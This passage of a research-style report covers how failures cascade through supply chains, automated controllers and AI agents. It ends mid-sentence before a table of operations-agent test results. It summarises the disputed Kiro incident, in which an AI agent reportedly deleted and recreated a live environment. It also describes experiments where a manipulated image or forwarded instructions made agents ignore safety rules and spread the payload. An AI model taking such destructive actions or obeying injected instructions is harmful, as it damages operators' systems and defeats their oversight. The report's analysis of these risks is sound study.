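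The comparison between firms is stronger evidence than the national figure, which depends on the model's assumptions about how easily firms replace one input with another. Other economists have blamed the long fall in industrial production on the loss of much of Japan's electricity supply after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The results for individual firms are not entirely secure either, because in a 2014 version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues, the effect on customers was negative but not statistically significant.

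It may seem surprising that trouble at a few firms affects a national economy at all, since good and bad luck at thousands of firms should mostly cancel out. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out when this fails, using sectors rather than firms. Let v be a sector's share of total influence on national output, including its effects on its customers and their customers. If each sector's independent shocks have a standard deviation of σ, then

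standard deviation of national output = σ × √(v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + ...)

With σ at 10%, this gives:

| Number of sectors | All have equal influence | One has 20% of the influence, the rest share 80% equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Shocks average out in the middle column but not in the last one. Large national swings therefore happen only if some sectors are far more important suppliers than others. The number of links does not matter by itself. Even if every sector bought from only one other, shocks would still average out as long as no supplier served a large share of the economy.

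The model assumes that firms can partly replace a scarce input by using more of others, so it suits gradual changes better than a sudden halt. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2022) simulated sudden failures using tax records of trade between about 90,000 Hungarian firms. It found 32 firms that could each disrupt about 23% of national production by failing alone. Size did not explain which firms these were. The simulation is pessimistic because customers cannot form new trading links. Carvalho and colleagues found that Japanese firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form such links.

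### NotPetya and Maersk

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine. The attackers hid it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Like attacks on npm packages, this one came through compromised software, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how NotPetya moved between computers by itself. It used EternalBlue, a tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked in April 2017, to enter computers that lacked a recent Windows update. It then searched their memory for administrators' passwords, which let it into updated computers too, so one computer without the update could expose a whole company. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had not kept track of the codes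 needed to recover the files.

At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, the malware disabled the computers that ran bookings and port terminals. Gates at its New York and New Jersey terminals stopped working, and staff switched to paper. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its shipping volume fell by only 20% because people did the work by hand, but the attack cost the company about $300 million.

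Maersk nearly failed to recover from NotPetya because its backups protected against servers failing independently, but not against a failure that could reach every copy. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, reports that about 150 servers called domain controllers held the records of who could use which system. Each copied its data to the others, so any of them could replace one that broke down. NotPetya wiped them all at once except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Staff carried its data to Britain and rebuilt the network from it.

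### How much NotPetya cost other firms

Crosignani and his co-authors identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. They compared these companies' customers with similar firms that had no such link. The customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points, according to the economists' summary of their work, *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021). They estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times the roughly $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported losing. As in the American disasters, customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

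The $7.3 billion figure is rough. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported an estimate from the study's first version that was about twice as high. The later version calls its figure conservative, but neither figure subtracts what competitors gained by taking over lost business, so the loss to the world economy could be smaller.

Crosignani and his co-authors found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or their customers' customers, whereas the study of Japan found that disruption spread further. One likely reason is that Maersk and others restored much of their work within days or weeks, while the tsunami destroyed factories. Listed firms also tend to have better access to credit than the small firms in the Japanese data. NotPetya's indirect victims drew on cash and bank credit lines, and did not cut investment or jobs.

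This cushion depended on the banks being able to lend. In *Pirates without Borders*, a conference discussion of the study, Gofman (2020) lists three channels through which a cyberattack could spread between firms: lost sales, reduced credit, and infected computers. If the malware had also disabled the banks that lent to the affected customers, a temporary loss of sales could have left those customers short of cash.

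### Change Healthcare

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 stopped payments, which caused a cash shortage. The company, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims from American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers and helps send payments back. At the time, it handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that criminals had used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They released ransomware nine days later, on 21 February. UnitedHealth then disconnected Change's systems. Witty said this kept the malware from spreading to other organisations, but the disconnection also stopped the payments and so caused the business disruption.

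Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not bill for the treatment. Cash reserves delay the effects of missed payments, as a factory's stock delays the effects of missed deliveries. A clinic with $300,000 in the bank and weekly costs of $100,000 would run out of money in three weeks if all payments stopped, or in five weeks if 60% of them stopped. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. The association was seeking help for its members, but the roughly $9 billion that UnitedHealth advanced to health care providers supports the association's account.

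Rival firms offered the same service, but a provider had to connect its billing software to the new firm and register with insurers before it could send claims, and thousands were trying to do this at once. If switching took a month, a clinic with three weeks of cash could run out of money before it finished.

### Jaguar Land Rover

The cyberattack on JLR is the clearest recent case of a disruption moving upstream to suppliers. The attack began on 31 August 2025, and the company halted production at its British plants the next day. JLR (2025) announced a phased restart from 8 October, beginning with its engine and battery plants.

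The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses major attacks, estimated the UK cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The centre counted more than 5,000 affected organisations and called the attack the most economically damaging cyber event in British history. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* reports that the centre put the cost of the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op earlier that year at £270 million to £440 million.

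The Centre produced the estimate from a model in October 2025, before production had fully recovered, and assumed that recovery might take until January 2026. JLR later said production was back to normal by mid-November, according to BTW Media, so the true cost may be nearer the bottom of the range. JLR's accounts show £260 million in special costs from the attack over two quarters, but this excludes the profit on cars it did not build.

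More than half of the estimated loss fell on JLR, according to Digital Watch's *CMC pegs JLR hack at £1.9bn with 5,000 firms affected*. The other organisations therefore lost less than £950 million in total, or under £190,000 each on average. A loss of that size could still put a small parts maker out of business. Claims Journal (2025) reports that some small suppliers told a parliamentary committee they had at most a week of cash left. In a survey of 84 local businesses, 35% had cut staff hours or asked staff not to work, and 14% were making redundancies. Firms in trouble may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages probably overstate the damage across the region.

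No single multiplier converts a firm's direct loss into the loss to everyone else. After the attack on JLR, other firms lost less than JLR did, whereas after NotPetya they lost four times as much as the attacked companies. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because one covers British economic losses and the other compares customers' lost profits with the costs that companies reported. They also reflect different positions in the supply chain. JLR sells mostly to dealers and drivers, who can wait for a car or buy another brand, but many of its suppliers have no other customer of similar size.

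Money was slow to reach the smallest firms. The attack had also disrupted JLR's invoicing, so the company had trouble paying suppliers. It was still clearing the backlog on 25 September, according to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to the company, and JLR offered some suppliers payment up to 120 days early. But in the BBC's *Impact on JLR supply chain might last months*, a local business leader said it was harder to get money to firms below the first tier, which sell to JLR's suppliers.

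In 2026, JLR announced 4,000 job cuts. David Bailey, an economist quoted in the University of Birmingham's *JLR job cuts*, warned against blaming the cuts on the attack alone, because the company also faced weak demand, tariffs and Chinese competition.

### Substitution, stock and automated ordering

Firms can adapt when a supplier fails. In February 1997, a fire destroyed an Aisin factory that made almost all of Toyota's supply of one type of brake valve. Toyota had only two or three days' stock and soon closed most of its Japanese assembly lines. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1998) describes how more than 60 other firms started making the valve, and Toyota's production was close to normal about a week later. These firms had worked with Toyota for years and trusted it to pay them, so firms without that history would probably have taken longer.

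Firms often adapt too late to prevent the first loss. After NotPetya, customers were more likely to add alternative suppliers and to stop buying from the companies that had failed them. Crosignani and colleagues describe these changes as persistent. The changes should make the next disruption less harmful, although two suppliers give little protection if both buy the same chip from one factory.

Larger stocks help most when a part is hard to replace. Suppose a plant uses £100,000 worth of a part each day, and holding stock costs 10% of its value a year. Nine extra days of stock would cost £90,000 a year. If a stoppage costs £2 million a day and the supplier has a 10-day outage once in 50 years, the extra stock saves an average of £360,000 a year. If the outage comes once in 500 years, the stock saves an average of only £36,000 a year, less than it costs to hold. Managers rarely know which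 frequency is right, and software that minimises stock may rely on records too short to include a long outage.

Holding more parts would not have helped JLR's suppliers, because they had lost their customer. They needed cash, credit or other buyers. A customer can shorten the stoppage by planning how to work without its main systems. Maersk's staff managed to work this way with little warning. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on 1 October 2026 that covers restoring a minimum level of operations before the longer rebuild, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

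Automated ordering can report a shortage within minutes, which gives a customer more time to find another source, but it can also send the bullwhip's exaggerated orders up the chain before anyone questions them. How exaggerated the orders become depends on the ordering rule. If the shop and wholesaler in the earlier example based their target stock on average orders over ten days rather than on the latest day, the first 10% rise in sales would increase the factory's orders by about 14% instead of 90%. Sharing the shop's sales figures with the factory would also help, because the factory could see that customers were buying only 10% more.

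A factory depends on the computers that place its orders. Insurance Business' *We don't know where 40,000 new cars are* argues that automated parts orders and real-time scheduling left JLR little slack when its main systems stopped. Toyota similarly closed all 14 of its Japanese plants for a day in March 2022 because a cyberattack had disrupted computers at Kojima, which makes plastic parts. These cases show that losing an ordering system can halt production even when the machines still work. They do not settle whether automation makes disruptions larger overall, and neither do the studies of Japan, the American disasters and NotPetya, which did not compare firms that order automatically with firms that order by hand.

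## Feedback between independent automated controllers and AI agents

In the bullwhip example, each firm's ordering rule is sensible, but together the rules turn a 10% rise in sales into a 90% rise in factory orders. Automated controllers can amplify each other's actions in a similar way, often within seconds. Controllers that are stable alone may be unstable together, because the designer of each one assumed that nothing else would respond to the same problem.

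### Why stable controllers can be unstable together

Suppose a pump keeps the water in a tank at a target level. Once a minute it measures how far the water is below the target (the error) and corrects a fraction g of it. If g is 0.8 and the water is 10 cm too low, the pump adds 8 cm, leaving an error of 2 cm. A minute later the error is 0.4 cm.

Now suppose n identical pumps serve the same tank and none of them allows for the others. Each corrects a fraction g of the same error, so

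new error = (1 − ng) × old error

The error shrinks only if 1 − ng lies between −1 and 1, which means that g must be below 2/n. One pump is stable for any g below 2, but three pumps are stable only if g is below about 0.67. With g at 0.8, the error in centimetres changes as follows (a negative number means there is too much water):

| Minute | One pump | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
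| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | −6 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −2.2 | −27.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 38.4 |

The three pumps add 24 cm of water to correct a shortage of 10 cm, then remove more than they added. An engineer who tested only one or two of the pumps would not see the problem. In a real tank, the swings would stop growing when the pumps reached full power or the tank overflowed.

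Delay makes this worse. Suppose the pumps act on readings that are a minute old. Two pumps facing a steady shortage of 10 cm add 16 cm, which leaves the water 6 cm too high. But the next reading they use still shows a shortage of 10 cm, so they add another 16 cm and the water is now 22 cm too high. Without delay, the total correction ng has to stay below 2 for the system to be stable. With a delay of one minute, the limit falls to 1. With two minutes, it falls to about 0.62, so even a single pump with g at 0.8 is unstable.

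The pumps overcorrect because they all act at the same moment on the same reading. If three pumps took turns, and each measured the level after the previous one had finished, a full round would multiply the error by (1 − g)³, or 0.008, and the tank would settle faster than with one pump. Each pump could instead divide its correction by the number of pumps. Either solution requires the controllers to have information about each other, which is difficult to arrange when they belong to different owners.

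### Two booksellers' pricing programs

In 2011, two Amazon sellers used programs to price new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011) reports that used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose laboratory wanted a copy, followed the prices and worked out the pricing rules, and Adweek quotes his findings. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

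Each rule had a plausible purpose. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen presumed that bordeebook had no copy and charged enough to buy one elsewhere if somebody ordered it. If the other seller's price had been fixed, either program would have chosen one price and kept it. But with both running, each daily round multiplied the prices by

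0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The prices therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. When Eisen's laboratory first looked, bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. Ten rounds would raise it to about $23.7 million, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's price.

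Prices would not have kept rising if the product of the two multipliers had been 1 or less, but neither seller could check this without knowing the other's rule. A maximum price would have been a simpler safeguard. An occasional check of the listing would have been too, since a price that starts at $100 and rises by 27% a day takes more than five weeks to pass $1 million.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

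Feedback disrupted US financial markets on 6 May 2010 in an event now known as the Flash Crash, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two main US market regulators, traces the start to the E-mini, an electronically traded contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

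At 14:32 Eastern time, on a day when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. An earlier program of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one finished in about 20 minutes, according to a summary of the regulators' report in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

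The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold many contracts for long. They soon started selling the contracts to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for the most intense period, the 14 seconds from 14:45:13. High-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of trading volume, more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

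This trading made volume a misleading input for the selling program. High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but much of this volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times, including the first sale, and all these trades count towards the volume. Each sale then lets the program sell another 0.09m contracts in the next minute. This is a branching process in which λ, the average number of further sales that each sale causes, is 0.09m. If m is 5, λ is 0.45 and the feedback raises total sales by about 80%. If m is 12, λ is above 1 and the selling accelerates until the program runs out of contracts. The real market had thousands of other traders, so this example shows only how a volume rule can respond to its own effects.

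By 14:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders. Trading restarted with an auction, prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

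The fall had already spread to the stock market because traders who profit from price differences between markets bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares. Many small investors also had standing orders to sell if a share fell to a certain price, and these orders pushed some shares down even after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 14:40. Most prices were back to normal by 15:08.

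The high-frequency traders received much of the public blame. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used transaction records for every account that traded the E-mini on that day and the three days before. They concluded in a 2014 version that these traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by selling quickly when buyers were scarce. In the final version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their trading and the price did not change during the crash. Their programs were apparently following the same strategies as on the calmer days before, so the danger is hard to detect by studying how such programs behave in normal conditions.

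The records include only completed trades, so they can't show who withdrew orders to buy. The role of the large seller is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, believes the seller placed only orders that waited for a buyer. Another study found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

The pause probably helped, because the E-mini stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. One event can't show whether buyers would have returned anyway, but the 2014 version of the study recommends wider use of short pauses followed by auctions. A pause adds slack to a tightly coupled market, and few people are harmed if they can't trade for five seconds. A power grid can't be paused this way, because generation has to match demand all the time.

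### How AI agents differ from fixed rules

In many current AI agents, a language model decides what to do next, such as which command to run or what message to send. Such an agent might set prices or move work between data centres, as simpler programs already do, but its interactions with other controllers are harder to predict.

The booksellers' programs responded to a single number, so anyone who knew both rules could calculate what would happen. A language-model agent can respond to almost any text, including another agent's mistaken report or an attacker's instructions. Nobody can list all these interactions in advance, which is what Perrow means by interactive complexity. Such an agent also has no known value of g, so engineers have to test groups of agents and cannot be sure a larger group will behave the same way.

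An AI agent may recognise an absurd situation that a fixed rule would miss, because the agent has general knowledge. A language model that set book prices would probably identify $2 million as too much for a used textbook, even if nobody had given it a maximum. It could still leave the price uncorrected if its instructions told it only to stay above a competitor's price.

Agents that learn from experience can create another kind of instability. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the greatest reward. A program learning alone will find the best strategy under fairly modest conditions. If several learn at once, each keeps changing the environment the others are adapting to, and they may cycle without settling. In theoretical models, unpredictable behaviour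 becomes more common as the number of learners grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which the leading AI systems of the time had behaved chaotically in this sense.

### Types of failure between agents

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. The examples here are hypothetical:

| Failure | Situation | Example |
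|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions | Two agents at one cloud company both move traffic to the same spare servers |
| Conflict | Agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would be better for all of them | During an outage, rival firms' agents reserve more servers than they need, so some firms get none |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Agents that sell electricity keep prices high together |

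They also list seven risk factors for such failures, three of which are particularly relevant to cascades. "Network effects" include errors that pass from agent to agent, as well as common-cause failures among agents built on the same model. "Destabilising dynamics" include feedback loops like those described above. "Multi-agent security" covers attacks that exploit the connections between agents. The other four are unequal information, competition that favours undesirable behaviour, difficulty in making trustworthy commitments, and goals or abilities that appear only in a group.

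Hammond and colleagues link the Flash Crash to two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but to none of their three types of failure, which are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The risk factors are more useful for infrastructure because an engineer can look for a feedback loop without first deciding whether the programs in it share a goal.

### Experiments on how errors and behaviour spread

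Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with simulated drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to move to the right, as in the United States, and another to move to the left, as in their version of Indian rules. A second model described each scene to both drivers. The trained drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each trained driver followed its own rule correctly, so the high failure rate is unsurprising given that the rules conflict. Still, the result shows that training an agent to do well in one setting can make it worse at working with others.

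Another of their experiments measured how information degrades as it passes from one AI system to the next. They took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to below 60% after eight rewrites. If the loss was steady, each rewrite removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers.

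That rate may not apply to agents that run infrastructure. A humorous rewrite may drop details on purpose, whereas an agent passing on a fault report has a reason to keep them. Both experiments also used models several generations old. Even with newer models, an error rate that seems acceptable for one step can be unacceptable for a chain. If each agent passes on 99% of the important facts it receives, about 18% are missing after 20 steps.

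Errors can also multiply as agents pass them on. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Gu and colleagues put one manipulated image into simulated networks of up to a million agents that could process images. The image made an agent ignore its safety rules and pass the image on in ordinary exchanges with other agents. The number of rounds needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles each round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. Lee and Tiwari got a similar result in 2024 with text alone, using instructions that each agent forwarded to the next. These attacks resemble the npm worms, but they spread through what agents read and don't need to install software.

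Behaviour can spread between agents without an attacker. In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, also described by Hammond and colleagues, groups of agents played a game in which cooperation benefited everyone but each agent could gain by being selfish. Successful strategies passed to later generations of agents. Groups of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, while groups of Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. Groups of GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, which a test of one agent for one round would not have shown.

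It is harder to establish that a behaviour has spread between agents outside such experiments. Suppose hundreds of agents working on the same task began to break the same rule. The behaviour might have passed between them in messages, but agents with similar training and tasks might also act alike without any contact. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need records of what each agent had read before it changed its behaviour.

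No investigation of the outages described above traced the failure to interactions between AI agents. The Flash Crash and the booksellers' prices involved fixed rules or conventional trading programs. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare in early 2025, according to Hammond and colleagues.

### Whether communicating agents could coordinate better

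Agents that communicate may be safer than fixed rules. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, since none of them gains by lying. In the tank example, three agents could agree that only one will act, which would multiply the error by 0.2 instead of −1.4. The simulated drivers could have avoided most of their failures with a single message about which way to move. Fixed rules can also include such messages, but only for situations the designer foresaw.

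This argument is strongest for agents that have the same owner and enough time to exchange messages. It is weaker when a decision takes a fraction of a second, as in high-frequency trading or the relays that protect a power grid. The agents also have to detect when they need to coordinate and interpret each other's messages the same way. If an agent reports that it will "reduce the load", it could be planning to reject requests or to move them to a neighbouring agent's servers.

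Agents with different owners have reasons to withhold accurate information. During a shortage, a firm's agent might exaggerate how many servers it needs, much as customers exaggerate their orders to a supplier that rations a scarce product. Communication between competitors can also lead to collusion. If the two booksellers' agents had been able to negotiate, they might have kept the textbook's price from reaching $24 million but still agreed to overcharge for it.

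A channel that carries plans can also carry errors and malicious instructions. Limiting it to a few standard messages, such as a planned action and its size, would preserve much of the benefit and leave less room for an attack like Gu's. But agents could no longer explain an unusual problem, which is where language models have the greatest advantage over fixed rules.

Hammond and colleagues also suggest using a variety of models to reduce the risk of common-cause failure, in which one defect affects every agent. However, their driving experiment shows that agents with different training may follow incompatible rules. Operators who mix models would therefore need to agree on conventions and test the mixture as a whole. For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues propose automatic pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour goes outside set limits, and caps on how many agents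 may interact. A cap is easy to justify in the tank example, where the system is stable with two pumps but unstable with three. Nobody yet has a formula for the safe number of language-model agents.

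## Human response time and automated repair

When a failure spreads, people have to detect it, diagnose it, get permission to act and repair it. A fast cascade may be over before they finish. Operators therefore automate much of the work, and some now give part of it to AI agents. Automated repair fixes many faults before anyone notices them, but it has also made several large outages worse.

### How long people take

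Detection time usually runs from when users feel the effects of an outage to when an operator can see them, as O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines it. In a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, the median detection time for outages with a high business impact was 37 minutes, and 29% of respondents reported an hour or more. These are respondents' own estimates, and New Relic benefits if detection looks slow.

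Google took 10 minutes to diagnose its June 2025 outage, and AWS took 50 minutes to diagnose its outage that October. In November 2026, Microsoft took three hours just to rule out a surge in traffic, and its engineers then suspected the automatic health checks. An alternative check brought some servers back but did not restore the service, according to iTnews' *Microsoft users caught up in global M365 outage*.

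*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of thirty incidents, attributes part of the difficulty to diagnostic information being scattered across different support systems. Large companies also have to find the right team to handle an incident. At Microsoft, this can take several rounds of discussion, and incidents may move from one team to another, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025).

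Authorisation is the hardest stage to measure. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) divides a standard incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, with no separate stage for authorisation. *FixItFlow* (2026) defines Microsoft's "time to mitigate" as the time from detection to resolution, so a long wait for authorisation would look the same as a slow repair.

Repairing a failure can take longer than finding its cause. Google needed about 30 minutes to turn off the faulty check after finding it, and AWS needed more than an hour and a half to restore its DNS records. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), by Ghosh and colleagues, examined 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. In 30% of them, poor documentation, procedures or manual work delayed the repair after engineers knew the cause, according to a summary by Satarin (2023). Complex causes delayed the repair in only 7%. The reasons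 for delay were unclear in more than a quarter of the incidents, so both shares could be higher.

The table puts these times in order and compares them with the speed of four failures:

| Time | Spread of the failure | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | Iberian blackout, from the first large disconnection to the loss of the whole grid | |
| 10 minutes | | Diagnosis at Google, June 2025 |
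| 13 minutes | Flash Crash, while the E-mini fell 5.1% | |
| 37 minutes | | Median detection time in New Relic's survey |
| 50 minutes | | Diagnosis at AWS, October 2025 |
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike's file crashes about 8.5 million computers | CrowdStrike withdraws the file |
| Under 2 hours | More than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers stop responding | |
| 3 hours | | Microsoft establishes that it has too few servers |

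Nobody could have diagnosed the Iberian cascade and acted within 32 seconds. In the Flash Crash, an automatic pause stopped the fall. People would have had time to limit the Microsoft 365 outage only if they had recognised it early. Microsoft first acknowledged the problem publicly at about 17:54 UTC, more than an hour and a half after it began, though its engineers may have known sooner.

### A race between spread and response

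Suppose 1 in 1,000 servers has failed and the number of failed servers doubles every 10 minutes. After t minutes, the failed share is

0.1% × 2^(t/10)

This reaches 80% when 2^(t/10) is 800, which takes about 96 minutes. If people can stop the spread completely, the result depends on when they do it:

| Response time | Servers failed | Servers saved, compared with losing 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.8% | 79.2% of the total |
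| 60 minutes | 6.4% | 73.6% of the total |
| 90 minutes | 51.2% | 28.8% of the total |

A 10-minute wait for approval doubles the number of failed servers, no matter when it happens. Early on, another 0.4% of the servers might fail during the wait, but between minutes 80 and 90, about another 26% fail.

The doubling time of a real failure varies, because growth may speed up as fewer servers share the load and must slow down once few are left to fail. The doubling time also matters more than anything the operators do. If it were one minute instead of ten, 80% of the servers would fail in less than 10 minutes, long before operators detected the median outage in New Relic's survey.

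### How automated repair goes wrong

A program can respond within seconds, at any hour, to thousands of small faults. Many repairs are also simple enough to automate. In the Teams study, engineers resolved nearly 80% of incidents without fixing code or configuration. They reversed a recent change in 22% and changed the infrastructure, for example by adding servers, in 21%. Reversing a change was significantly faster than correcting the code by hand.

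Automated repair can make a failure worse if the program treats one shared fault as many local ones. Under a common rule, the program removes any server that fails a health check from service and gives its work to the others. Suppose 100 servers each run at 70% of capacity. If one breaks down, removing it raises the load on the others to about 71%. If a shared defect makes 40 servers fail the check, removing them raises the load on the remaining servers to about 117%, and they fail too.

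Microsoft's automatic rerouting had this effect in November 2026. During the outage, engineers also prepared software that would continually find and restart unresponsive servers, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft gives initial explanation for outage; says ‘servers were unexpectedly unavailable’*. Restarting could help a stopped server but did not fix the defect.

Automated repair can also remove healthy capacity, as AWS's load-balancer health checks did in October 2025. It can act on stale data, as happened when an AWS program replaced a new DNS plan with an old one during the same outage. It can also make the same mistake in many places at once. On 23 July 2026, a faulty maintenance program removed critical network routes in Microsoft's West US cloud region and caused several hours of disruption, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026). An engineer removing routes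 one at a time might have noticed the damage and stopped.

One safeguard is to make a program stop removing servers and call an engineer when, say, 20% have failed their checks. If the servers really are broken, users will keep getting errors until the engineer responds. The engineer also takes over at a bad time, after the automation has changed the system and failed to repair it.

### What automation leaves to people

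In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work left to operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones that are hardest to automate. Operators have to watch for rare faults, although people are poor at staying alert when almost nothing happens. They also have to take over when the automation fails, although they have had little recent practice and may not know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment in operator training.

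Suppose an engineer used to repair 100 faults a year and a program now handles 99 of them. The engineer then practises on only one real fault a year, the one the program could not fix.

In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) presents supporting evidence from Rayo and colleagues, who reanalysed 18 aircraft incidents and accidents. They found that automatic safeguards could miss a fault and delay the crew's diagnosis, or give false alerts that led the crew to do the wrong thing. Some systems counteracted the crew's attempts to recover, and control could pass to the crew late and abruptly. These cases show how automation can hinder people, but not how often it does, because the sample excludes flights on which automation corrected a fault without incident.

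Woods proposes displays that show what the automation will do next, so that people can intervene earlier. Operators can also practise with the automation turned off. These exercises take staff away from other work, and running one on a live service could cause an outage.

### The Kiro incident

AI operations agents diagnose faults in running infrastructure and can change it themselves. The best-known incident involving one is disputed. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes without human intervention, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Kiro reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment of a system customers use to examine their AWS costs. The resulting 13-hour disruption affected parts of mainland China. The account came from the Financial Times, which cited four unnamed people.

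Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

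The two accounts are largely compatible, since Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro had deleted the environment. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose such a drastic repair. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done so too, although nobody knows whether an experienced engineer would have. The damage stayed within one service, so this was not a large cascade.

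Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's AI tools previously had an operator's permissions without this requirement. The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

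In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages with a "high blast radius". Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that changes made with AI assistance were among several factors. This is evidence about the risk of writing software with AI help, which differs from the risk of letting an agent repair a live system.

### Tests on one problem at a time

Researchers test operations agents by putting faults into working copies of online services. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, set 90 problems for three agents, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex, are general coding tools, while Stratus is built for operations. The results without distracting minor faults were:

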